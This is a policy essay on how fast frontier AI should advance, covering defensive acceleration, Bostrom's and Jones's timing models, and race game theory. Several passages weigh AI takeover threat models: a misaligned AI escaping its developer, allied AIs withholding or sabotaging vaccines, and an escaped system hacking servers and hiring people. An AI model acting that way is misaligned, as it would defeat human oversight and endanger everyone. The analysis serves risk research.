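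In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism. He now wants the law to require evaluators and to let government testers or licensed outsiders block a model. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress shows that an evaluator can publish information that outsiders need, even under a voluntary arrangement. But a law would not by itself solve the problem of pay. Karpf also distrusts rules that a leading company has helped to write, since they may require little more of it than it already does.

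He objects to who controls the slowdown, but he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. A regulator with its own well-paid inspectors could enforce a waiting period or a cap on research compute across all American companies at once. That would also remove one of the main reasons companies restrain themselves so little, which is the fear that American competitors will overtake them.

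## The case for building defences first

Advocates of racing, halting and pacing all treat the speed of frontier research as the main thing a government can control. Other writers think this makes the choice look harder than it is. Hospitals can patch their software and schools can clean their indoor air however fast frontier research moves. A government that gets enough of this done can slow research with less fear of an attack it cannot counter.

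### Choosing which technology comes first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom named this approach differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could be fully enforced, and a single breach could be fatal if the technology were something like a self-replicating nanobot. But he thought governments could still influence the order in which technologies arrived. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors as early as possible and biological weapons as late as possible. He also thought superintelligence was worth having early, because it could help against the other dangers.

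Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for research funders and regulators. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk while bringing forward those that reduce it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on that paper, describes three kinds of risk-reducing technology:

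- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture does this for power plants, and a working alignment method would do it for AI.
- **Defensive technologies** leave the dangerous technology as it is and limit the harm. Seat belts do this for cars, and patched software does it for AI hacking.
- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

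In the expected-loss model, an alignment method lowers m, the chance of losing control, while patches and vaccines mainly lower g, the chance of defeat.

Sandberg thinks building defences first works best when a tool acts directly on the problem and money can speed it up. One example is encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Engineers are trying to replace today's encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to crack nearly all of it. Protective work also needs less agreement than a ban, because a ban can fail if one country ignores it, while a vaccine may need only one willing funder.

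The approach is less reliable for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict. Sandberg also expects it to fail in zero-sum contests. A missile shield, for example, protects one country by weakening its rival's deterrent, so the rival will try to defeat it. Only someone planning a biological attack would have a similar reason to defeat another country's air filters.

### Defences that need no trusted ruler

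The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, calls it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He wants to shift the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more. He sorts defences by the kind of threat they address:

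| Class of defence | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Armies, missiles, broken supply chains | Local power and food production, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Clean indoor air, early detection, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks that people readily agree are hostile, such as hacking and fraud | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems |
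| Information | Material whose hostility people dispute, such as possible misinformation | Crowd-written notes on social media posts, prediction markets |

Among physical defences, he considers ordinary resilience more neglected than missile defence, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.

Buterin wants these tools to work even if the people in charge are incompetent or malicious. He thinks free societies do best where attack is difficult, as in Switzerland, which is protected by its mountains. Where attack is easy, someone can offer protection and then stay in power permanently. The protector may also cause the danger, and Buterin notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic.

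In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends without any government mandate. Air filters have already slowed the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to stop the spread. He would rather build that kind of protection than follow Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a race and dictate terms to China. He thinks such a race could combine the dangers of competition with those of concentrated power.

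### What better defences do to the choice of speed

If Buterin is right, g depends on how much a country spends on protection and how widely people adopt it, as well as on how fast its AI research advances. Suppose new defences halve the chance of defeat at both speeds in the first example of the expected-loss model. Slowing down then adds 10 percentage points of defeat risk instead of 20, and the break-even ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

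The result depends on which defences the country builds. If they cut the risk of defeat by five points at either speed, slowing down still adds 20 points and the ratio hardly changes. A government that wants to slow down should therefore favour defences that help most when its AI is weaker than its opponent's. For example, paper records and offline backups can keep a hospital running after an attack that its software failed to stop.

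Defences may also lower m, because a well-patched internet would be harder for misaligned agents to take over. But that would also make racing safer, which can weaken the case for slowing down.

| Effect of better defences | m_fast | m_slow | g_fast | g_slow | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first example) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Halve the chance of defeat | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
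| Cut the chance of defeat by five points | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| Halve the chance of losing control | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| Halve both | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the expected loss at either speed is about half what it was, but the break-even ratio is unchanged. The defences are well worth having, but they don't help the government decide how fast to go.

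People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can therefore support the same defences. Someone who wants to slow down may see them as a way to make that feasible. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 set of proposals by Fist, Khan and colleagues from the Institute for Progress, suggests instead that resilience could let AI advance further before pacing becomes necessary. If pacing does become necessary, the paper proposes moving resources from the riskiest AI research to safety, resilience and the wider use of existing AI.

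### A head start for defenders

One way to strengthen defence is to give defenders a powerful model before attackers can get one. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already use frontier models to find and fix software flaws. Fist and colleagues propose a larger, three-year national effort called Operation Patchlight, which would give AI security tools and free compute to the defenders of critical infrastructure. They also propose using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of vulnerable code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of flaws.

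By their estimates, Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, and AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months. Defenders with the newest model would therefore have about three times the capability of attackers using the best open-weight one. That advantage disappears if the attacker is a rival state with an equally good model. Defenders also have to install patches, and a better model cannot always do that for them.

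Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes using the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare all of society for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls this time an adaptation buffer. Capabilities spread because matching any fixed level of performance rapidly gets cheaper, even as training the best model gets more expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

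Toner therefore thinks that trying to keep a fixed capability from terrorists forever would become more intrusive and less effective. She compares it to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large enough plot of land. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that AI gets harder to control as more developers build it, and that the controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can monitor.

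During the buffer, power companies could rework their security, governments could plan for recovery from a major cyberattack, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment. Toner sees two ways to gain time. Developers can delay the open release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can forecast them earlier so preparations start sooner. She thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens has already begun.

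The buffer may be too short. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. That was about four months after they wrote, enough time to patch many programs but not to rebuild a power grid's control systems. Toner herself doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

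Slowing frontier research has mixed effects on the buffer. It delays new dangerous capabilities, but if followers don't slow down too, they catch up sooner after each one appears. Delaying public release while giving defenders access avoids that problem, but it doesn't stop a model from escaping control inside the company.

Defenders' need for frontier models also varies by threat. To find a software flaw before an attacker does, a defender may need a model at least as good as the attacker's. But in biology, Fist and colleagues think attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can increasingly provide. Defenders mainly lack factories and other physical infrastructure, and AI can do less to speed up their construction. Faster AI progress would then help attackers more than defenders, and slowing it would help defenders even if they did nothing else.

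Most of the biological defences Fist and colleagues recommend don't need a frontier model. They want companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers, and the government to stockpile respirators and keep vaccine factories on standby. They also recommend spending $80 million a year on an early-warning network to look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and among travellers. Buterin said in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, that many basic measures against disease weren't happening, even though they would need at most $5 billion of government money and no authoritarian powers.

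### Who would pay, and for what

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, offers an explanation for this neglect in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). He points out that safety is often a public good, so those who provide it can't charge everyone who benefits. The makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. In Buterin's essay, which Nielsen admires, Buterin argued that the pursuit of profit would not produce the right technologies, but he did not explain how to change the market.

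Buterin's 2025 essay suggests that the law could make the users, sellers and developers of AI liable for the damage it does. The law could also hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophic attack. This second rule would give a cloud company good reason to secure its servers. It would work less well for a hospital, which might be sued after an attack it never had the money to prevent.

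Buterin proposes "deep funding" for work that has no paying customer, such as maintaining free software. Jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and competing AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other projects. This could help a fund choose between unglamorous projects, but governments or donors would still have to provide the money.

They would also have to decide what counts as defence. In his 2023 essay, Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify, but argues that borderline cases don't invalidate the principle, just as disputes about taxes don't make freedom a useless idea. Nielsen expects more difficulty, because most technologies are in some sense dual-use and many nuclear powers have described their weapons as defensive. Buterin's argument is convincing for air filters and vaccines, but AI that finds software flaws is a central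 case, and it is useful to both attackers and defenders.

Experts can also misjudge a technology. Sandberg describes how, in the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

With a dual-use model, much of the protection comes from giving it to the right people first. Somebody has to choose those people, which conflicts with Buterin's wish for defences that need no trusted authority. A software company that wasn't chosen might remain exposed while its competitors fixed their flaws. Publishing the patches would help everyone, but it would also show attackers where to find flaws in systems that hadn't been updated.

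### When the attacker is a superintelligence

Buterin acknowledged in his 2023 essay that better defences did not settle what to do about superintelligence. The criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said his plan might work if strong AI were 50 years away. They argued that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, the world would also have to slow down the dangerous work.

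In 2025 he said that if the risk was high and time was short, he would start with liability. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The approval would cover every chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its armed forces.

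This was a notable step for Buterin, who had worried in the 2024 interview that the system for enforcing a pause would amount to a kind of global government, which people would take over for other purposes. His design tries to limit that danger by leaving consumer devices alone and treating all industrial chips equally. But a pause would switch off most of the AI defending hospitals and power grids, while criminals could keep running smaller models on home computers. Defences that don't depend on large data centres would therefore have to be in place before the pause.

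Buterin considers liability and the pause temporary measures, because he thinks anything a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. He wants to use the time to block the ways an AI might take over the world. Cyber defence would make it harder for the AI to hack computers, biological defence would protect people from an engineered plague, and information defence would help them resist manipulation.

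However, a superintelligence could avoid the best-defended route. In the interview, Buterin said that strong defences in one area could compensate for weak ones in another. One reader objected that good cybersecurity does nothing to stop a biological attack. This objection is especially serious if the attacker can find and choose the weakest point, which might be one that nobody has thought of.

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July, Buterin (2025) applies his argument to AI 2027, a scenario with one ending in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. He points out that the scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. People with medicine that advanced should also have much better protection against engineered diseases, so he thinks a successful biological attack is far from certain.

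A commenter in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, replied that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied and would be producing those defences, so they could withhold a vaccine or make a poor one. Many more AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods and data. This is a serious problem for Buterin's reply, since advanced defences would protect people only if at least some advanced AIs were trustworthy. Protection that people can build and check themselves, such as air filters and simple offline systems, avoids that problem but is unlikely to be enough on its own.

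Nielsen worries most that some technologies may have no adequate defence. He uses the term "recipes for ruin" for ways to threaten civilisation that would be trivial to carry out and that people haven't used only because nobody knows them. He thinks defensive acceleration is very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he sees it as a good start that doesn't address how to avoid discovering them. More capable AI would probably make such discoveries more likely, so even a country with excellent defences could have reason to restrict some research.

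## The case that superintelligence is itself the defence

More capable AI may uncover new ways to destroy civilisation, but a superintelligence that people could trust might be the best protection against them. It could design vaccines, find flaws in power grids and help governments avoid wars. People who expect this consider delay itself dangerous, because each year without such a system leaves the world exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and badly built AI.

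### Risks that build up and risks that come once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, lasts as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition, so the total risk grows each year. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends with it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across it twice as fast does not halve the danger.

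Launching superintelligence is mainly a step risk. If the launch goes well, the system can then reduce many state risks, which is why Bostrom cares about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose, with invented figures, that people will eventually develop both advanced nanotechnology, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and superintelligence, with a 20 per cent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, it cannot manage the arrival of superintelligence, so humanity has to survive both and the total risk is 28 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent, because a safe superintelligence can manage the arrival of nanotechnology.

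However, a later launch gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe. If the years spent on nanotechnology reduced the launch risk in this example to below about 11 per cent, developing nanotechnology first would be safer. The best order therefore depends on how fast safety improves.

### How long to wait

The earlier model of when to launch gave an acceptable level of launch risk. It can also show how long to wait. If h is the background risk per year and m(t) is the launch risk after t years of waiting, then:

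Chance of survival = exp(−ht) × (1 − m(t))

Differentiating with respect to t shows that waiting still improves the chance of survival as long as:

Yearly fall in m > h(1 − m)

The factor (1 − m) appears because a background catastrophe costs humanity only the futures in which the launch would have succeeded.

Suppose launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and that a safe launch ends the background risk. Launching at once then gives an 80 per cent chance of survival.

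| Background risk per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 14 years | 4.5% | 89% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 2% | 2 years | 16% | 80.5% |
| 3% | None | 20% | 80% |

A background risk (h) of 2 per cent a year is very high, since it adds up to about 86 per cent over a century. At that level the best wait is hardly better than an immediate launch. But getting h wrong can considerably lower the chance of survival. A government that waited 14 years because it believed h was 0.5 per cent would have only a 72 per cent chance of survival if h was really 2 per cent. If it instead launched after two years because it believed h was 2 per cent, and h was really 0.5 per cent, its chance would be 83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if it had waited 14 years.

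If air filters, patched software and arms control cut the background risk from 2 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the best length of delay would grow from 2 years to 14. The case for hurrying towards superintelligence as a defence is therefore strongest when people have few other defences.

### Counting ordinary deaths

In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the risk of death for each person now alive. About 170,000 people die every day. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which corresponds to a 2.5 per cent risk of death each year. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison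 with Russian roulette.

His simplest model is a go/no-go choice between launching immediately and never launching. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit is so high because superintelligence is assumed to raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

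Bostrom then considers delaying the launch. He finds that if the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, an immediate launch is best, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, 1.3 years is enough.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also varies its assumptions about what people value. The next table uses the paper's results and adds one change at a time to the case in which risk falls by a tenth each year.

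| Version of the model | Best wait if launch risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a safe launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The best length of time to wait varies a lot from row to row, but the risk accepted at launch stays high. In the last version, people launch when the risk has fallen to about 18 per cent if it started at 20 per cent, and to 21 per cent if it started at 50 per cent.

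### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until developers could deploy AGI and any pause before they do. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and may not know which design will matter. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions, build oversight for it and use it to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress at that stage, which slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

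In one of his scenarios, launch risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 per cent a year for the next year and 5 per cent a year for five years after that. A risk of 20 per cent would drop to about 14 per cent after 0.3 years and to 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years. The following five years would remove only 2.4 percentage points more. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

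If such a burst is coming, it can be worth hurrying to reach it and then pausing, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case he considers, AGI is ten years away and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until then. If the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent and the decision-maker can choose when AGI arrives, the best plan is to get it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

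The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured how fast safety would improve with a finished AGI to study. Amodei's view that researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023 supports the general idea, but it doesn't show that launch risk would fall by 30 per cent in four months. Hurrying to AGI could also leave researchers less prepared to use the pause well.

The length of the pause should also depend on what happens during it. Near-AGI systems might spread bioweapons or raise the risk of war, and doubling the death rate in Bostrom's scenario shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In one scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average launch risk from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the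 risk slightly, because developers can launch sooner when a system keeps passing. Bostrom stresses that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) examines a similar gamble in which the main prize is wealth. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. A typical American values a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further consumption. In the model, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth then no longer makes up for the risk.

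How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, which economists call log utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise living standards 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefits of extra consumption shrink faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the AI carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction each year, they should not run it at all in either case.

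In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk when people adopt the AI, much like Bostrom's launch. He calculates the largest risk worth taking:

| What a safe AI provides | Risk-aversion coefficient of 2 | Risk-aversion coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

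Even infinite wealth does little to justify the gamble, but longer lives do justify it. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in this model, from 100 years to 200. Bostrom's go/no-go limit is much higher because he assumes people would live 35 times as long and does not discount the future. If he assumed life expectancy only doubled, his limit would be 50 per cent. Both models depend heavily on the medical benefits, so someone who doubts that superintelligence would quickly lengthen lives should accept much less risk.

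Jones leaves out safety research, though he notes that it might justify a delay. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) adds the option of pausing to do that research. A coding error distorted the paper's original results. The corrected version, from August 2025, finds that a pause is best in some cases where the original did not.

Governments can also spend money to make safety improve faster. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from US policymakers' valuation of a life at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. In the earlier example with a background risk of 0.5 per cent, suppose such spending made launch risk fall by a fifth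 each year instead of a tenth. The best wait would shrink from 14 years to 10 and the chance of survival would rise from 89 to 93 per cent, so people who want superintelligence soon and people who want it safe would both gain.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's focus on people now alive keeps the waits short, but he presents it as one perspective among several and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. If the aim is instead to prevent extinction, ordinary deaths no longer count as background risk. With a launch risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, and a background risk of 0.5 per cent, the best wait is then 14 years, compared with eight months when ordinary deaths count.

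Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait before launching superintelligence. In the version of Bostrom's model where every year of life counts equally, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer could wait about 11 years, by which time launch risk would have fallen to around 6 per cent. Bostrom points out that concern for one's own family does not clearly favour waiting, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

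People now alive also have conflicting interests. Old, ill or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. However, a patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own life, while a government or company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Jones raises the related worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate much more risk than the average person.

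Critics also object to what the go/no-go calculation would permit. Bostrom notes that the chance of extinction in his model could stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. The calculation would then favour killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because the 3 per cent who survive in the first case could at least have descendants and rebuild.

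A defender can reply that the calculation only compares life expectancies, which leaves open what anyone may do to reach the higher one, and that killing people on purpose is different from allowing a technology that might kill them. That is a fair answer to the extreme example, but it is less reassuring in the later models, where a decision-maker knowingly launches at a risk of around 20 per cent. Jones accepts that his own model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the death of a tenth of the population, and he says that people who see extinction as worse might accept less risk.

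Long life may not require superintelligence. If specialised AI or ordinary research were about to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people could expect to still be alive then. His analysis leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the system. Including them would make launching less attractive.

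### Pausing at the last moment

A developer can pause before deployment only if it is far enough ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he puts the current lead at a few months and thinks it is unclear who is ahead.

Even a short pause could be valuable if safety improves as quickly as Bostrom supposes. In the scenario above, six months would reduce launch risk from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent, more than two-thirds of the reduction available in 1.3 years. But the developer would have used up its lead, and the next company to reach AGI might not pause. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, Bostrom thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were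 idle. They would probably have to negotiate this agreement before the last moment.

Pausing earlier has its own dangers. If nothing goes wrong, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends.

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that real deployment would probably be gradual. But a company has to run a finished AGI to study it, so the pause carries the monthly risk of escape that Gan's model includes. At the start of Bostrom's scenario, launch risk falls by about two percentage points a month, so under the waiting rule the pause remains worthwhile unless the chance of escape is above about 2.5 per cent a month. After four months, launch risk is falling by only a third of a point a month, and an escape risk of 0.4 per cent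 a month would cancel the gain. A long pause is therefore safe only if the company can contain the system very reliably.

### Whether a safe launch would end the danger

The waiting rule has so far assumed that a safe superintelligence removes all background risk. Suppose instead that it lowers the yearly risk from h to k. Waiting then improves the chance of survival as long as the yearly fall in m exceeds (h − k)(1 − m). If superintelligence reduces the background risk only from 2 per cent to 1, the best wait in the standard example grows from 2 years to 8. If it has no effect on the background risk, delay does not lower the chance of survival, and people should wait for as long as safety keeps improving.

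Even after one developer launches a superintelligence safely, a more careless company could launch a misaligned one. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs. Nuclear weapons make defence especially hard, because a misaligned AI would not need to build any weapons if it could provoke people into using the ones they already have.

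*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post from the Existential Risk Observatory, examines whether AI that obeys its owners could stop AI that does not. It describes overlapping defences, in which security software or monitoring may catch what alignment tests missed. But the defending AI would have to obey the law, so it could not break into other people's servers to hunt for copies of an escaped system. The escaped system could hack servers, steal money and use it to hire people. The defender, however, might have public trust, government help and far more legal resources. The post's assessments are speculative, and it concludes that humanity might still face an existential threat even if researchers had solved alignment.

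Harris, in *Summary*, describes an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that reducing existential risk is worth less if the overall risk is high, because people who survive one danger are likely to fall to another. If superintelligence left a background risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity would last about another century on average. That would weaken the case for waiting a long time to build it for the sake of a vast number of future generations.

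To end the danger from other AI, a superintelligence might need the power to stop any rival project, even one that had not yet broken a law. Governments could grant that power, but whoever controlled the system would then control the future of AI everywhere, and perhaps much else. If governments refused, the superintelligence would remain one powerful defender among several, and some of the background risk would continue.

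## How a rival's response changes the answer

The expected-loss model treats a rival's behaviour as fixed, but a real rival responds to what the other side does. If the United States slowed down, China might do the same, carry on as before, or speed up because it could now win. Game theorists study such choices by looking for stable outcomes, in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. Both sides may be stuck in a stable outcome that neither likes.

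### Giving up safety for speed

Many later race models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it causes a disaster, every team scores 0. Otherwise, the winner scores 1 and every other team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to one another.

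Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's s. That would earn it less than s − Δ, while accepting defeat would earn it (1 − e)s. It therefore lets the leader win as long as:

s ≤ Δ / e

If teams consider losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, leaving a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If they mind losing half as much, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

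Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2 and e is 1, the average risk of disaster is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. Knowing who is ahead can also add to the danger. If no team knew any capability, even its own, two teams would choose full safety in this example and five would run a 60 per cent risk. A runner-up that sees a narrow gap knows how much safety it must give up to close it, whereas a team that doesn't know its position only slightly improves its odds of winning by giving up a little safety.

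Secrecy is not a reliable remedy, though. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. A state that cannot see what its rival is doing may cut fewer corners, but it has little reason to believe the rival is keeping a promise to slow down.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe have examined when a country that is behind cuts corners to catch up. Such a country has less to lose by gambling, since it would probably be beaten anyway, but the gamble makes sense only if the gap is small enough to close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, provides some experimental evidence that falling behind makes people less careful. Governments may behave differently from people playing a game,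 but if the finding carries over, American measures that push China further behind could also make Chinese developers less careful.

In Gan's model, several laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. If all three followed the same limit on compute for capability research, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent. Under his formula for arrival dates, that longer transition would require each laboratory to cut capability research from half of its compute to less than 0.1 per cent, which is close to a moratorium.

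If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to about 54 per cent. Gan finds that competition for the prize explains most of the difference between the racing and coordinated risks. However, he chose the strength of that competition to make the laboratories spend half their compute on research, so his model cannot be used to measure how strong it really is.

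Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so they would all slow to the coordinated pace on their own. This resembles the AI Futures Project's plan for companies to publish their research. Gan points out that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### When both sides would rather wait

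Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation modelled the race between two states as a prisoner's dilemma in 2025. According to Tan, they found that joint restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. For example, if racing alone would gain a state 4 units of advantage but add an expected loss of 3 from misalignment, the state races. If the expected loss is 5, it holds back as long as its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

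Roussel and colleagues work out how bad losing control must be for this to happen when one state is ahead. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and five quantities:

- **Δ** is the capability gap between them.
- **σ** is technological uncertainty. When it is small, even a narrow lead almost guarantees victory.
- **W** is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything.
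- **c** is the cost of losing control, in units of the value of winning safely.
- **s** is the chance that the winner's superintelligence is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses to make its system safe and 0.85 for one that races.

A safe win scores 1, a safe loss scores 1 − W and a catastrophe scores −c for both states. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

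A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. The frontrunner's chance of winning then becomes:

Racing alone: P / (P + (1 − P) × exp(−B))

Pausing alone: P / (P + (1 − P) × exp(B))

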